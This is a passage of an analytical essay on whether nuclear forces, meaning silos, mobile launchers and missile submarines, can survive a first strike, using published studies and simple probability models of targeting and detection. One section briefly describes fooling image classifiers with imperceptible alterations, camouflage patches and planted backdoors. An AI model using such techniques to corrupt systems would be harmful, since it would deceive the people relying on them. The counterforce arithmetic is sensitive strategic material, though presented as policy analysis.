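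Miles concludes, unusually, that the United States should not discourage Russia and China from putting several warheads on each silo-based missile. The missiles would be more tempting targets, but each side would need fewer warheads to cover them and could keep more for retaliation. This works only if enough other weapons are sure to survive, and Miles assumes that mobile launchers and submarines at sea always do. By his estimate, about 70 percent of American warheads on missiles are safe if every submarine is at sea, and less than 40 percent on an ordinary day, when about half the submarines are in port. His model is useful for comparing thresholds, but it can't measure the effect of a small improvement in finding submarines or mobile launchers because it sets the probability of destroying them at zero.

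### Wu's model of China's survivability

For decades China accepted a force that met none of the stricter standards. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a political scientist in Beijing, assessed that force with a simplified nuclear exchange model, which calculates what one side would have left for retaliation after the other attacked it. He applied the model to China's forces facing the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured."

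Some rough numbers give an idea of how much such a result depends on the assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) estimated that China's land-based force of 2010 included about 50 missiles able to reach the continental United States. If we set aside submarines and interception, the formulas above give these results for 50 launchers:

| Kill probability | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
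|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

The kill probabilities here are illustrative and do not come from Wu. At 0.90, a government that thought one surviving missile was enough would consider the force very secure, while a government that wanted ten would consider it hopeless. At 0.99, neither would be satisfied. Warning would probably have mattered more than any of these differences. Mobile launchers are much harder to hit once they have dispersed, so the same arsenal could have fared very differently in a surprise attack than in an attack during a crisis.

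Wu infers from the gap between China's force and the usual requirement that China's own criterion for effective deterrence is very low. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* supports this inference, describing how China built a small and arguably very vulnerable force after its first nuclear test in 1964, then modernised it slowly for more than three decades. In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu attributed this to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and to its leaders' preference for political control over survivability. Li offers a related explanation, that Chinese strategists worry less about a sudden nuclear attack than about nuclear threats. On that view, China must be able to show in a crisis that some of its weapons would survive, but it need not keep them constantly ready.

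It is harder to say whether such a low standard is enough to deter an attack. The United States did not attack China in 2000 or 2010, but it may not have wanted to, in which case China would have been safe with an even weaker force. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu looked for the threshold in earlier crises. He argued that an attacker's doubt about a perfect first strike deters only if it is great enough, and that the necessary level lies somewhere between no chance of retaliation and assured retaliation.

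His main example is 1969, when the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China five years after the first Chinese test. Wu thinks this shows that the doubt was then too small. In his account, Moscow and Washington began to believe that China could retaliate only after it deployed the intermediate-range DF-3 missile in the mid-1970s, and China's own leaders were not confident until the mid-1980s. The case suggests that a very weak force may not prevent nuclear coercion. But because the Soviet Union did not carry out its threats, the case does not show how strong a force must be to prevent an attack.

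### What China's larger force has changed

China had roughly two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War and about eight dozen by 2021, according to Wieninger's *China's Nuclear Rise* (2025). The Washington research institute CNAS (2022) put China's total stockpile at 350 warheads in 2021 and projected 620 to 1,250 by 2030. China had reached 620 by January 2026, if Kristensen and Korda's estimate is right. They count roughly 130 mobile launchers, and adding the Pentagon's figure of more than 100 loaded silos gives at least 230 missiles.

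If an attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each missile, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying every missile is 79 percent against 24 missiles, 38 percent against 96, and 10 percent against 230. China's growth has therefore made a large difference if its rival's kill probability has stayed at 0.99. If that probability has risen to 0.999, the chance of destroying all 230 is still 79 percent, and the rival's improvement has cancelled the effect of the whole expansion. In his Livermore talk, given before the new silo fields were publicly known, Wu considered it highly unlikely that the United States could reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level, because China had the money and technical skill to respond.

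Analysts disagree about how much the new missiles have improved China's security. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, applies Wu's model to China's current force and to a hypothetical force for 2035. It concludes that the part able to retaliate would remain quite small, mainly because China has relied so heavily on silos. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, describes two war games held in 2022 about a conflict over Taiwan. The organisers found that a larger and more varied arsenal made China's second strike more survivable. Such games are better for studying how players behave than for estimating how many launchers an attack would destroy, because that number depends on the designers' assumptions.

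The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a growing force can have more surviving warheads even as the surviving share falls. Miles estimated in 2023 that about 80 percent of China's deployed warheads were on mobile missiles and submarines, which he counts as survivable. He thought the share would drop to about 35 percent if China filled 300 new silos, put more warheads on its missiles and roughly matched the United States and Russia. Eighty percent of the 350 warheads in the CNAS estimate for 2021 would be 280. If China matched the roughly 1,300 warheads that Miles counts on American missiles, 35 percent would be about 455.

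Most of those 455 would survive only as long as the United States could not find China's mobile launchers and submarines. Suppose an attacker had a kill probability of 0.95 against each of 100 loaded silos and 0.5 against each of 130 dispersed mobile launchers. On average, five missiles would survive in the silos and 65 on the road. Raising the kill probability to 0.99 for silos would destroy four more missiles, while raising it to 0.6 for mobile launchers would destroy 13 more. If the attacker got good enough at finding mobile launchers to reach 0.95 against them too, the total surviving would fall from 70 to about 12.

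## Whether land-based missiles can still be protected

The kill probabilities in that comparison were assumptions. Published work suggests that an attacker could achieve 0.95 against silos by firing two accurate warheads at each. Achieving the same probability against mobile launchers would require tracking more than a hundred vehicles across a very large country, and nobody has shown publicly that this is possible.

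### Silos and accuracy

An attacker knows where the silos are, so an attack's success depends mainly on how close the warhead lands. In their Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press write that a submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a silo rose from 9 to 90 percent because of better missile guidance and better ways of determining the submarine's position before it fires.

A standard approximation gives a sense of how large this change was. Let *r* be the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and let *d* be the median miss, so that half the warheads land closer than *d*. The chance of destroying the silo is then

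1 − 0.5^((*r*/*d*)²).

A warhead with a 9 percent chance of destroying its target has a median miss distance nearly three times its destructive radius. At 90 percent, the median miss is a little over half that radius. If the warhead's explosive power stayed the same, its accuracy must have improved about fivefold. An attacker that relied on explosive power alone would have needed a warhead about 120 times as powerful, because the destructive radius grows only with the cube root of the power.

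In 1985, a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo would have required about 24 of these warheads, and now it requires one. Lieber and Press think that a plausible strike could eliminate a force of 200 hardened silos. If two warheads were aimed at each silo and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, two silos would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about 13 percent. With three warheads per silo, or 600 in total, the chance that none survived would be 82 percent. These figures assume that the weapons work as modelled. Shared errors of the kind Bunn and Tsipis studied would make the result much less certain, and Lieber and Press say that any real strike would depend on many technical and strategic factors.

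Soviet land-based missiles already threatened American silos in the early 1980s, but submarines can fire from much closer. Li puts the flight time of a submarine's missile at 14 minutes from 4,000 kilometres away, about half that of an ICBM. This gives a defender less time to launch its silo missiles before the warheads land.

Conventional weapons are less of a threat to silos than their precision might suggest. Lieber and Press pointed out in 2016 that the most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has the force of about 300 tons. The conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, and jamming, air defences or bad weather can make it miss.

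A defender can dig more silos, but an attacker now needs only two or three warheads per silo, down from dozens. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos, it would use 640, about two-thirds of the warheads on its deployed submarine missiles. If only 100 of the silos were loaded, an average of one missile would survive. The empty silos would greatly increase the number of warheads used in the attack without saving many missiles. They protect the force only if the attacker runs short of warheads or needs them for something else, and only while the attacker doesn't know which silos are loaded.

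Launch on warning can still counter an accurate attack, but only if leaders have time to order it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate how much time an American president would have. US doctrine requires both satellites and radars to detect an attack before the president can launch the silo missiles, and the order must come at least nine minutes before the enemy's warheads arrive. If Russia fired a ballistic missile from its base at Dombarovsky at the silos around Minot, North Dakota, the president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed the attack. If Russia instead used a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its missile early and flies low through the atmosphere, the president would have about two minutes. Radar would detect the glide vehicle nine minutes later than the ballistic missile, and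 it would arrive three minutes sooner.

Fetter and Sankaran don't think the loss of warning time matters much yet, since Russia would need hundreds of glide vehicles to threaten 400 silos. They suggest that if Russia built that many, Washington could stop requiring radar confirmation and rely on satellites that detect both the launch and the hot vehicle in flight. That would restore the president's time to decide, but it would remove the check from a sensor that works on a different physical principle. The attacker's twelve-minute gain could therefore make a mistaken launch somewhat more likely without making any silo easier to destroy.

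A government that waits out an attack can no longer expect many of its silo-based missiles to survive if the attacker has enough accurate warheads. Russia, China and North Korea therefore rely heavily on missiles on mobile launchers.

### Finding a launcher and keeping track of it

Finding a mobile launcher means knowing where it is at one moment. To destroy it with a missile, the attacker must still know roughly where it is when the warhead lands. This requires following the launcher and recognising it again after it passes behind a hill or joins other traffic. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that many flaws in the debate arise from neglecting this process, especially how an attacker's beliefs about a launcher's position change over time.

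Li calculated what a gap in tracking costs. A launcher that has driven at speed *v* for a time *t* could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(*vt*)², so doubling the gap quadruples the area. If the launcher keeps to roads, the attacker only has to cover the roads inside the circle. Li used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, and assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. The number of warheads needed for one launcher is then

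*n* = 0.17 × π(*vt*)² / (2 × 2.875).

Li applied this to a 14-minute gap, the flight time of the submarine's missile. The other rows below extend his formula to an attacker that last detected the launcher some time before firing.

| Time from last detection to impact | Area to search at 20 km/h | Warheads per launcher at 20 km/h | Warheads per launcher at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 68 km² | 2 | 8 |
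| 30 minutes | 314 km² | 9 | 37 |
| 60 minutes | 1,257 km² | 37 | 149 |
| 120 minutes | 5,027 km² | 149 | 594 |

Li concludes from these calculations that the United States could destroy all twenty launchers if it had located them. In his most demanding case, with launchers driving at 90 km/h through a very dense road network, the attacker would need about 80 warheads for each launcher, or 1,600 in all. At the time, the United States had 1,632 warheads of a single type on its submarines.

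That conclusion depended on the size of the force. China now has roughly 130 launchers. If they moved at 40 km/h, an attacker that knew every position at the moment of firing would need about 1,040 warheads, slightly more than the United States has on its deployed submarine missiles. If the attacker had last detected them an hour before impact, it would need about 4,800 warheads even if the launchers moved at 20 km/h, which is more than the entire American stockpile. Detecting them half an hour before impact instead would reduce that number by three-quarters. Having sensors pass overhead somewhat more often could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads needed, as long as the attacker could still tell which vehicle it was following.

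Fetter and Sankaran give broadly similar figures. They estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them. The attacker would not need such a barrage if it could send new coordinates to its missiles in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. American ballistic missiles also release their warheads about ten minutes after launch, and the warheads can't manoeuvre after that. Better tracking would therefore be of limited use until the attacker had also built a new kind of missile.

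### What satellites can detect

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran say these conditions occur over land about 30 percent of the time. Using weather records for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year. Radar works at night and through cloud. One radar mode produces images that analysts can search for parked vehicles, and another detects moving vehicles by the slight change in the frequency of their echoes.

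In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press compare the present with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors, and can pass what they collect to commanders much faster. In 2017 Lieber and Press supported their case with geospatial analysis and models based on unclassified information, using North Korea as their example. North Korea has about one-eightieth of China's area, and aircraft can observe part of it from outside its borders. Evidence that radar can cover most of its roads would be important for North Korea's deterrent but would be weak evidence about the balance between the largest powers.

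Li examined the harder case of tracking a launcher moving through China at 20 km/h, using a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites. Each satellite could observe a given point for about 13 minutes before the next one took over. Li found that a satellite would have at most about a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher on a road beside buildings or hills, and almost no chance on a road with trees on both sides. The radar also measures only movement towards or away from it, so a launcher driving straight ahead at right angles to its line of sight could disappear from the data for roughly 36 to 100 seconds. Almost any turn would also hide the launcher briefly. If it turned at a busy junction, the radar would then detect several vehicles and could not distinguish the launcher from the others.

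The launcher's crew could also make it harder to detect with a flat-sided cover that reflects less of the radar's signal back. Li calculated that the United States would need 50 satellites to get the same coverage if the echo were reduced to a fifth, and 200 if it were reduced to a fiftieth. He thought the competition between mobility and tracking did not favour the United States.

Official cost estimates supported the same conclusion. Fetter and Sankaran report that in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites. It would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for twenty years, but could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Coverage 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Congress had already cancelled an earlier programme because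 of its cost.

Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, came closest to modelling the whole problem. He simulated how often different satellite constellations would detect launchers, modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position, and then planned attacks that covered the resulting areas. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. An opponent could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had. Carr and MacDonald (2018) had earlier replied to Lieber and Press that improving technology did not by itself mean a dramatically new era had begun.

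Satellites have become cheaper since the Congressional Budget Office made its estimate. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 small radar satellites by late 2024, at $5–10 million each, and at least four other companies had announced constellations. Each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites designed in 2007 could, so matching 21 large ones would take about 2,100 small ones, at $10–20 billion before launch costs. That is less than the old estimate, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radars could observe the Earth's surface persistently.

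No one was publicly known to have such a constellation in 2024. Commercial operators have probably launched more radar satellites since then, and governments reveal little about what their own can do. If costs continue to fall, the safety of mobile missiles will depend less on the price of the satellites and more on whether the defender's countermeasures work.

### What machine learning adds and what deception takes away

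A large satellite constellation would produce far more images than people could examine. A machine-learning classifier trained on labelled pictures can distinguish launchers from ordinary lorries in new images, quickly enough for the attacker to act before a launcher has moved far. Software can also compare sightings with road maps and past movements to narrow the area that satellites need to search next. The US military has been studying whether such systems could spot North Korean preparations for a missile launch.

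Paul Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects a breakthrough in finding these missiles to come from combining technologies rather than from any single one. He thinks AI will combine satellite images with drone video, tracked mobile phones, hacked computers and reports from informers. Most of the underlying technology comes from commercial companies, so he expects rapid progress. He says the American, Chinese and Russian programmes are highly secret, which makes his forecast hard to check.

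A calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose 130 launchers are moving among 200,000 lorries, and a classifier recognises every launcher but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would wrongly flag about 200 lorries, more than the number of real launchers. A second sensor with the same error rate would almost eliminate these false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, because both sensors would be wrong about the same lorry only once in a million cases on average.

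The defender's best response is to make the attacker's sensors all fail at once. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. More familiar methods include camouflage netting, which can distort a launcher's heat signature, and jammers, which can interfere with radar. Fetter and Sankaran also think it would be fairly cheap to set up hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for each real one, with AI generating traffic that resembles the real messages.

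Classifiers also fail in ways that their users may not notice. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from images taken at an oblique angle, then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. Defense One reported this in 2021, and image recognition has improved a good deal since, so the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems. The gap between accuracy and confidence is more worrying, because a leader deciding whether to attack would see only the confidence.

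An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. The altered image often fools other classifiers too, so an enemy can develop its deception on a substitute classifier without access to the real one. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He 2026), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites research on patterned patches meant to hide objects from aerial detectors and on backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an enemy plants in a classifier.

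Neither side can be sure of winning this contest. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recent defences against altered images, but according to Fetter and Sankaran nobody has found a way of altering images that always works. The attacker in a nuclear war has the harder task, because its software must succeed the first time. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile defence system. Engineers had to make eleven software changes before it worked properly. A defender that keeps its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises gives the attacker no chance to make such corrections.

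### How well the defender operates its launchers

These authors disagree partly about facts, including how many satellites are needed for tracking and how much several kinds of sensors can achieve together. Tests and access to classified data could settle much of this, at least in principle.

They disagree at least as much about how skilfully the defender would operate its missiles. MacDonald put this question at the centre of the debate in a talk at Stanford University, summarised in CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023). He argued that other scholars implicitly assume that states will operate their mobile missiles badly, and so greatly underestimate how hard the missiles are to track. His later model combined several kinds of sensor, as Bracken recommends, but he still concluded that simple changes in operating practice could keep the missiles survivable today, and that technical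 countermeasures could do so into the near future.

States may not make those changes. Li described an exercise, reported by China's official news agency, in which the launchers began their patrol only after a simulated nuclear attack. Their crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. Li thought that waiting until after an attack to move was far too late, since the attack might already have destroyed the missiles. He recommended that China occasionally move a few launchers in peacetime, in bad weather and without warheads, and hide them at new sites. The account is about twenty years old and may not describe current practice, but it shows that a state can own mobile missiles without planning to use their mobility well.

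Even a skilful defender has to get its launchers out of their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker that can detect preparations to leave may not need continuous tracking, because it could strike before the launchers disperse. Bracken writes that no country had ever dispersed its whole mobile force, and that doing so would make a crisis much more dangerous. A government might therefore delay until it was too late. Bracken also thinks that Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to recognise how vulnerable better tracking could make their small forces.

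The evidence favours the defender for China and Russia, which have the space, money and technical skill to hide their missiles. Fetter and Sankaran agree that capable states have this advantage, but they are unsure whether governments will consider hiding sufficient without also building more weapons. Li worried that if the United States merely claimed it could track every launcher, American leaders might believe the claim and take more risks in a crisis, and Chinese leaders might start keeping nuclear warheads on missiles that had previously moved without them.

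## Whether submarines can be found

Satellites can photograph a mobile launcher whenever it is in the open, but they cannot see a submarine that stays deep, because seawater absorbs radar waves close to the surface and scatters light. Sound is therefore the main way to detect a submarine at any distance, and shipyards have spent decades making submarines quieter. In 2009 the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and its French counterpart *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites the accident as a sign of how hard such boats are to detect, even for each other.

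The attacker also has to find every submarine on patrol. A British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads. American submarines average 69 each, and those on patrol carry more if others are in overhaul without their missiles. Either load is several times the ten warheads that Glaser and Fetter used as their lower threshold for unacceptable damage.

### What each sensor can detect

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones and does not reveal the listener's position, so it is the main sensor of attack submarines, which navies build to hunt ships and other submarines. Background noise from waves, shipping and sea life limits what it can detect. Software is used to classify faint sounds as submarines or noise, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in Schelling's warning systems. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of these classifications an hour,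 so operators have to reduce the sensitivity to limit false alarms, and they miss some submarines as a result.

Stefanick quotes a Chinese study of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a long array fixed to the seabed at 5 to 63 kilometres. The ranges vary so much because noise and the way water carries sound both vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a hundredfold increase in noise would reduce the detection range to a tenth, because the sound's intensity would fall with the square of the distance. Seawater bends and reflects sound, so this rule is only rough.

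*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming oceans will also change how well submarines can hide. According to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*, NATO scientists' modelling showed that warming could sharply reduce sonar ranges in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, because warmer surface water bends sound downward.

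Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it works against a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so they can leave. One type of active sonar has a range of about 3.5 to 5 kilometres in the Yellow Sea. A navy can make active sonar more useful by placing receivers, which an enemy crew can't hear, far from the transmitter. This suits a navy that is guarding its own waters and doesn't mind being heard.

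A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, reports that one manufacturer claims a range of 1,200 metres for its current detector. A detector ten times as sensitive would reach only about 2.6 kilometres. Some people claim that new quantum sensors, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms or electrons, could detect a submarine at 6 kilometres. That would take 125 times the sensitivity of the current detector, which already works on a quantum principle. Coy adds that detection is also limited by the operator's ability to tell a submarine from natural magnetic noise.

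Radar can't reach a deep submarine, but it can sometimes detect the surface disturbance from its wake. American and Soviet scientists worked on this method for years. The disturbance is largest when a submarine is fast and shallow, but missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth. Stefanick found no evidence that satellites could reliably detect a submarine patrolling this way while keeping false alarms low.

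Laser light penetrates further. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* credits a US Navy system with a range of 200 metres, and Chinese scientists hope to reach 500 metres from a satellite. Stefanick's rough calculation suggests that would be difficult. A satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses, its laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second, which would take 2 kilowatts of laser power. If each pulse lit a spot no wider than the submarine, the satellite would search about 250 square kilometres an hour, hardly more than one attack submarine can search with sonar. Clouds block the laser, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait. Other objects of the same size would produce false contacts.

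### Searching an ocean

A detection range of a few kilometres is useful only if the hunter is already nearby. Suppose *n* hunters each move at speed *v* and detect any submarine within a distance *r*. If the submarine moves about at random in an area *A*, the chance that they have found it after a time *t* is

1 − *e*^(−2 × *r* × *v* × *n* × *t* / *A*).

Stefanick applies this kind of calculation to five Chinese or Russian missile submarines in about 3 million square kilometres of home waters. Ten American attack submarines search for them at 10 km/h with a detection range of 10 kilometres. His assumptions favour the hunters, who get no false alarms, face no defenders and know which part of the sea each boat patrols. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find them all in 63 days. If they moved, it would take about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding each one.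 The chance of having found all five by then would be 77 percent if the searches were independent.

The table extends his calculation to other detection ranges and to an open-ocean patrol area of 30 million square kilometres. It shows how long ten attack submarines would need to have a 95 percent chance of finding one moving submarine.

| Detection range | Home waters (3 million km²) | Open ocean (30 million km²) |
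|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 years | 51 years |
| 10 km | 6 months | 5 years |
| 50 km | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100 km | 19 days | 6 months |

A sonar with 10 percent more range would shorten the search by only about 9 percent. Small improvements in detection therefore shorten the search only slightly, and there is no point at which one more improvement suddenly exposes the whole fleet. An attacker planning a disarming strike must also know where every submarine is on the same day, and it may lose track of a submarine within months of finding it.

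An attack submarine that has found another submarine has to follow it to keep contact. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the attack submarine must manoeuvre to work out where the target is. It needs to be faster than the target while staying quiet enough to avoid detection. American crews did this against Soviet submarines during the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China.

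Aircraft and seabed sensors could pass occasional detections of submarines to a computer that joins them into tracks. False alarms produce false tracks, which look the same as real ones. Above a certain density of false alarms, such a system can lose the submarines even with unlimited computing power.

Underwater drones are cheaper than attack submarines but have much less endurance. According to a Chinese study, an American drone with a better power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h before running out of energy. That would take less than two weeks, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months, so the drones would have to follow it in relays. Stefanick estimates that if each drone could signal to a replacement 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Doubling the signalling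 range would reduce the number to 25,000, but a louder signal is easier for the submarine's crew to hear. Nuclear-powered drones could last longer, but he expects them to cost nearly as much as crewed attack submarines.

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is less reassuring. It advises the US military to expect drones that can track American missile submarines, because developers are improving drones' endurance and sonar, and because small, slow drones are hard to detect. This is a good reason to doubt that a submarine's crew would always know it was being followed. But a drone with limited endurance still has to signal its replacement, and the number of drones needed depends mainly on how far that signal can travel undetected. A fleet of 100,000 is hard to imagine at today's prices, though automated research might lower them.

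### The case for transparent oceans

The best-known argument that submarines will no longer be able to hide relies on combining many kinds of sensors. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, imagine a dense network of satellites, aircraft, ships, drones and seabed instruments. It would collect sound, heat, magnetic and chemical traces, biological signals and particles from the submarine's reactor. Computers would compare these data with a detailed model of the ocean and look for anomalies. A submarine that was almost silent might still be detected in another way, so its designers would have to suppress every trace at once.

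The arithmetic of fixed sensor networks lends this argument some support. A search by moving hunters gets faster in proportion to detection range, but the number of fixed sensors needed to cover an area falls with the square of the range. Covering 3 million square kilometres would take roughly 9,500 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, but only about 380 with a range of 50. Because these sensors would monitor the whole area continuously, a submarine could not avoid detection by moving into water that had already been searched.

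Bradbury and colleagues estimated an 80 percent chance that the oceans would be transparent by the 2050s. At a workshop in 2019, they chose ten issues that would affect the outcome, such as batteries, underwater communication and the ability of submarines to avoid detection. They judged how strongly progress on one issue would influence another, usually giving a probability of 75 or 90 percent, and added opinions based on sixteen publications. They then combined these judgements using a program designed for intelligence analysts. The estimate fell to 71 percent for a state without favourable geography and rose to 88 percent if submarines made no progress in avoiding detection. Because 88 percent is only slightly higher than 80, they concluded that better stealth would not keep submarines from being found.

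These percentages summarise the group's opinions. The study contains no estimate of how far the sensors would reach, how many a navy would need or what they would cost. Much of the evidence is thin. A single 2015 report by the naval analyst Bryan Clark supports judgements on eight of the ten issues and is the only source on batteries. The group concluded from a paper on detecting sharks through DNA in seawater that new sensors were 90 percent likely to be able to find the next generation of quiet submarines. The whole network could be much less likely to work than any one part, because it would need sensors, computing, communications, batteries, drones and a way to integrate them, all working together. If each of these six had an independent 90 percent chance of being good enough, the chance that all of them were would be 53 percent. The true figure on these judgements should be higher, because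 progress in one would probably come with progress in others.

Other experts in the same university project disagreed. According to the study's foreword, the naval historian Norman Friedman had concluded in an earlier report that missile submarines were likely to become less vulnerable. The two sides also partly describe different periods, so each could be right about its own. Stefanick is most confident about the next twenty years, while the Australian forecast by Bradbury and colleagues is for the 2050s, when submarines now under construction will still be in service.

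China has begun to build a network of sensors for detecting submarines. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that the network has five layers, from the seabed to space, and that Beijing intends to extend it across several seas and oceans. This is good evidence that China is trying, but it doesn't show that the network can follow a quiet submarine. Stefanick expects such technology to help China protect its own missile submarines before it threatens American ones, because sensors are much easier to install, power and repair near home.

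### What AI can add to sonar

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) used order-of-magnitude calculations to compare what the most frequently cited detection technologies would have to achieve with what physics and foreseeable engineering allow. In an MIT talk on the project, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained why most of them fall short. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors would not remove the limits that matter now, and lasers and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

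The one exception Sanchez found was passive sonar, where AI can improve processing by picking out faint patterns that older software would treat as noise. But the improvement in the unclassified research was "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary," and he considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

The square rule for sound gives a rough estimate of the value of a small gain. If AI let an attack submarine recognise a signal half as strong as before, its detection range would grow by about 41 percent, and the six-month search in home waters would still take more than four months. To finish it in a week, the hunters would need a range of about 270 kilometres, which means recognising signals roughly 700 times weaker. Software can't recover information that the noise has destroyed, and the defender can use the same software to listen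 for the hunters.

Sanchez's conclusion is better supported than the Australian forecast because it rests on the limits of particular sensors. It is weakest on AI, because navies keep their best sonar recordings and processing secret, and published research may lag well behind what they can do. An unexpected advance in detection is more likely to come from sonar processing than from a satellite laser, since better software alone would not remove the obstacles facing the other methods.

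### Why the answer differs by country

American missile submarines patrol alone and have tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific to hide in. According to Coy, their missiles can fly about 12,000 kilometres, so the submarines can threaten China from most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The submarines rely on making the first step, detection, impractical, so the US Navy doesn't have to assign many other ships to protect them.

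Russian and Chinese submarines cannot rely on the open ocean to the same extent. Their ports are close to American allies, and an enemy can place sensors at chokepoints, the narrow passages the submarines must use to leave their home waters. One of these, the Miyako Strait, is about 250 kilometres wide. Three seabed arrays could cover it if each could detect a slow submarine at 52 kilometres, but 25 would be needed if the range were only 5 kilometres. In the Australian forecast, Bradbury and colleagues also argued that detailed knowledge of local waters makes sensing more effective, citing a 2019 article by Owen Cote. They cited the same article for the view that submarines will probably find ways to avoid detection.

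Detection also depends on how noisy a submarine is, but public information about noise is poor and often old. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarine as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarine. Some Chinese sources rated an early Jin as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis began. Russia's newest submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones.

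Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines mainly in bastions, which are home waters that they defend with aircraft, surface ships, attack submarines, mines and seabed sensors. This gives the attacker less water to search but makes the search dangerous. Suppose the defender finds hunters at an average rate *a*, and a hunter finds missile submarines at a rate *b*. The chance that the defender finds a given hunter before it finds its target is then

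*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the defender's rate is three times the hunter's, the defender wins this race 75 percent of the time. Even at equal rates, five hunters searching independently for one target each would have only a 3 percent chance of all succeeding. If a hunter is secretly following a missile submarine, the submarine can also lead it across a line of friendly sensors. Decoys waste more of the hunters' time, and Russian designers have proposed a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres.

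The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt for missile submarines, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to about 50 in 2022, and it would need many of them for a conventional war. Defending bastions takes up ships and aircraft that could do other jobs. For China, a quieter submarine that could patrol the open Pacific might take fewer resources in the long run, provided it could get through the chokepoints.

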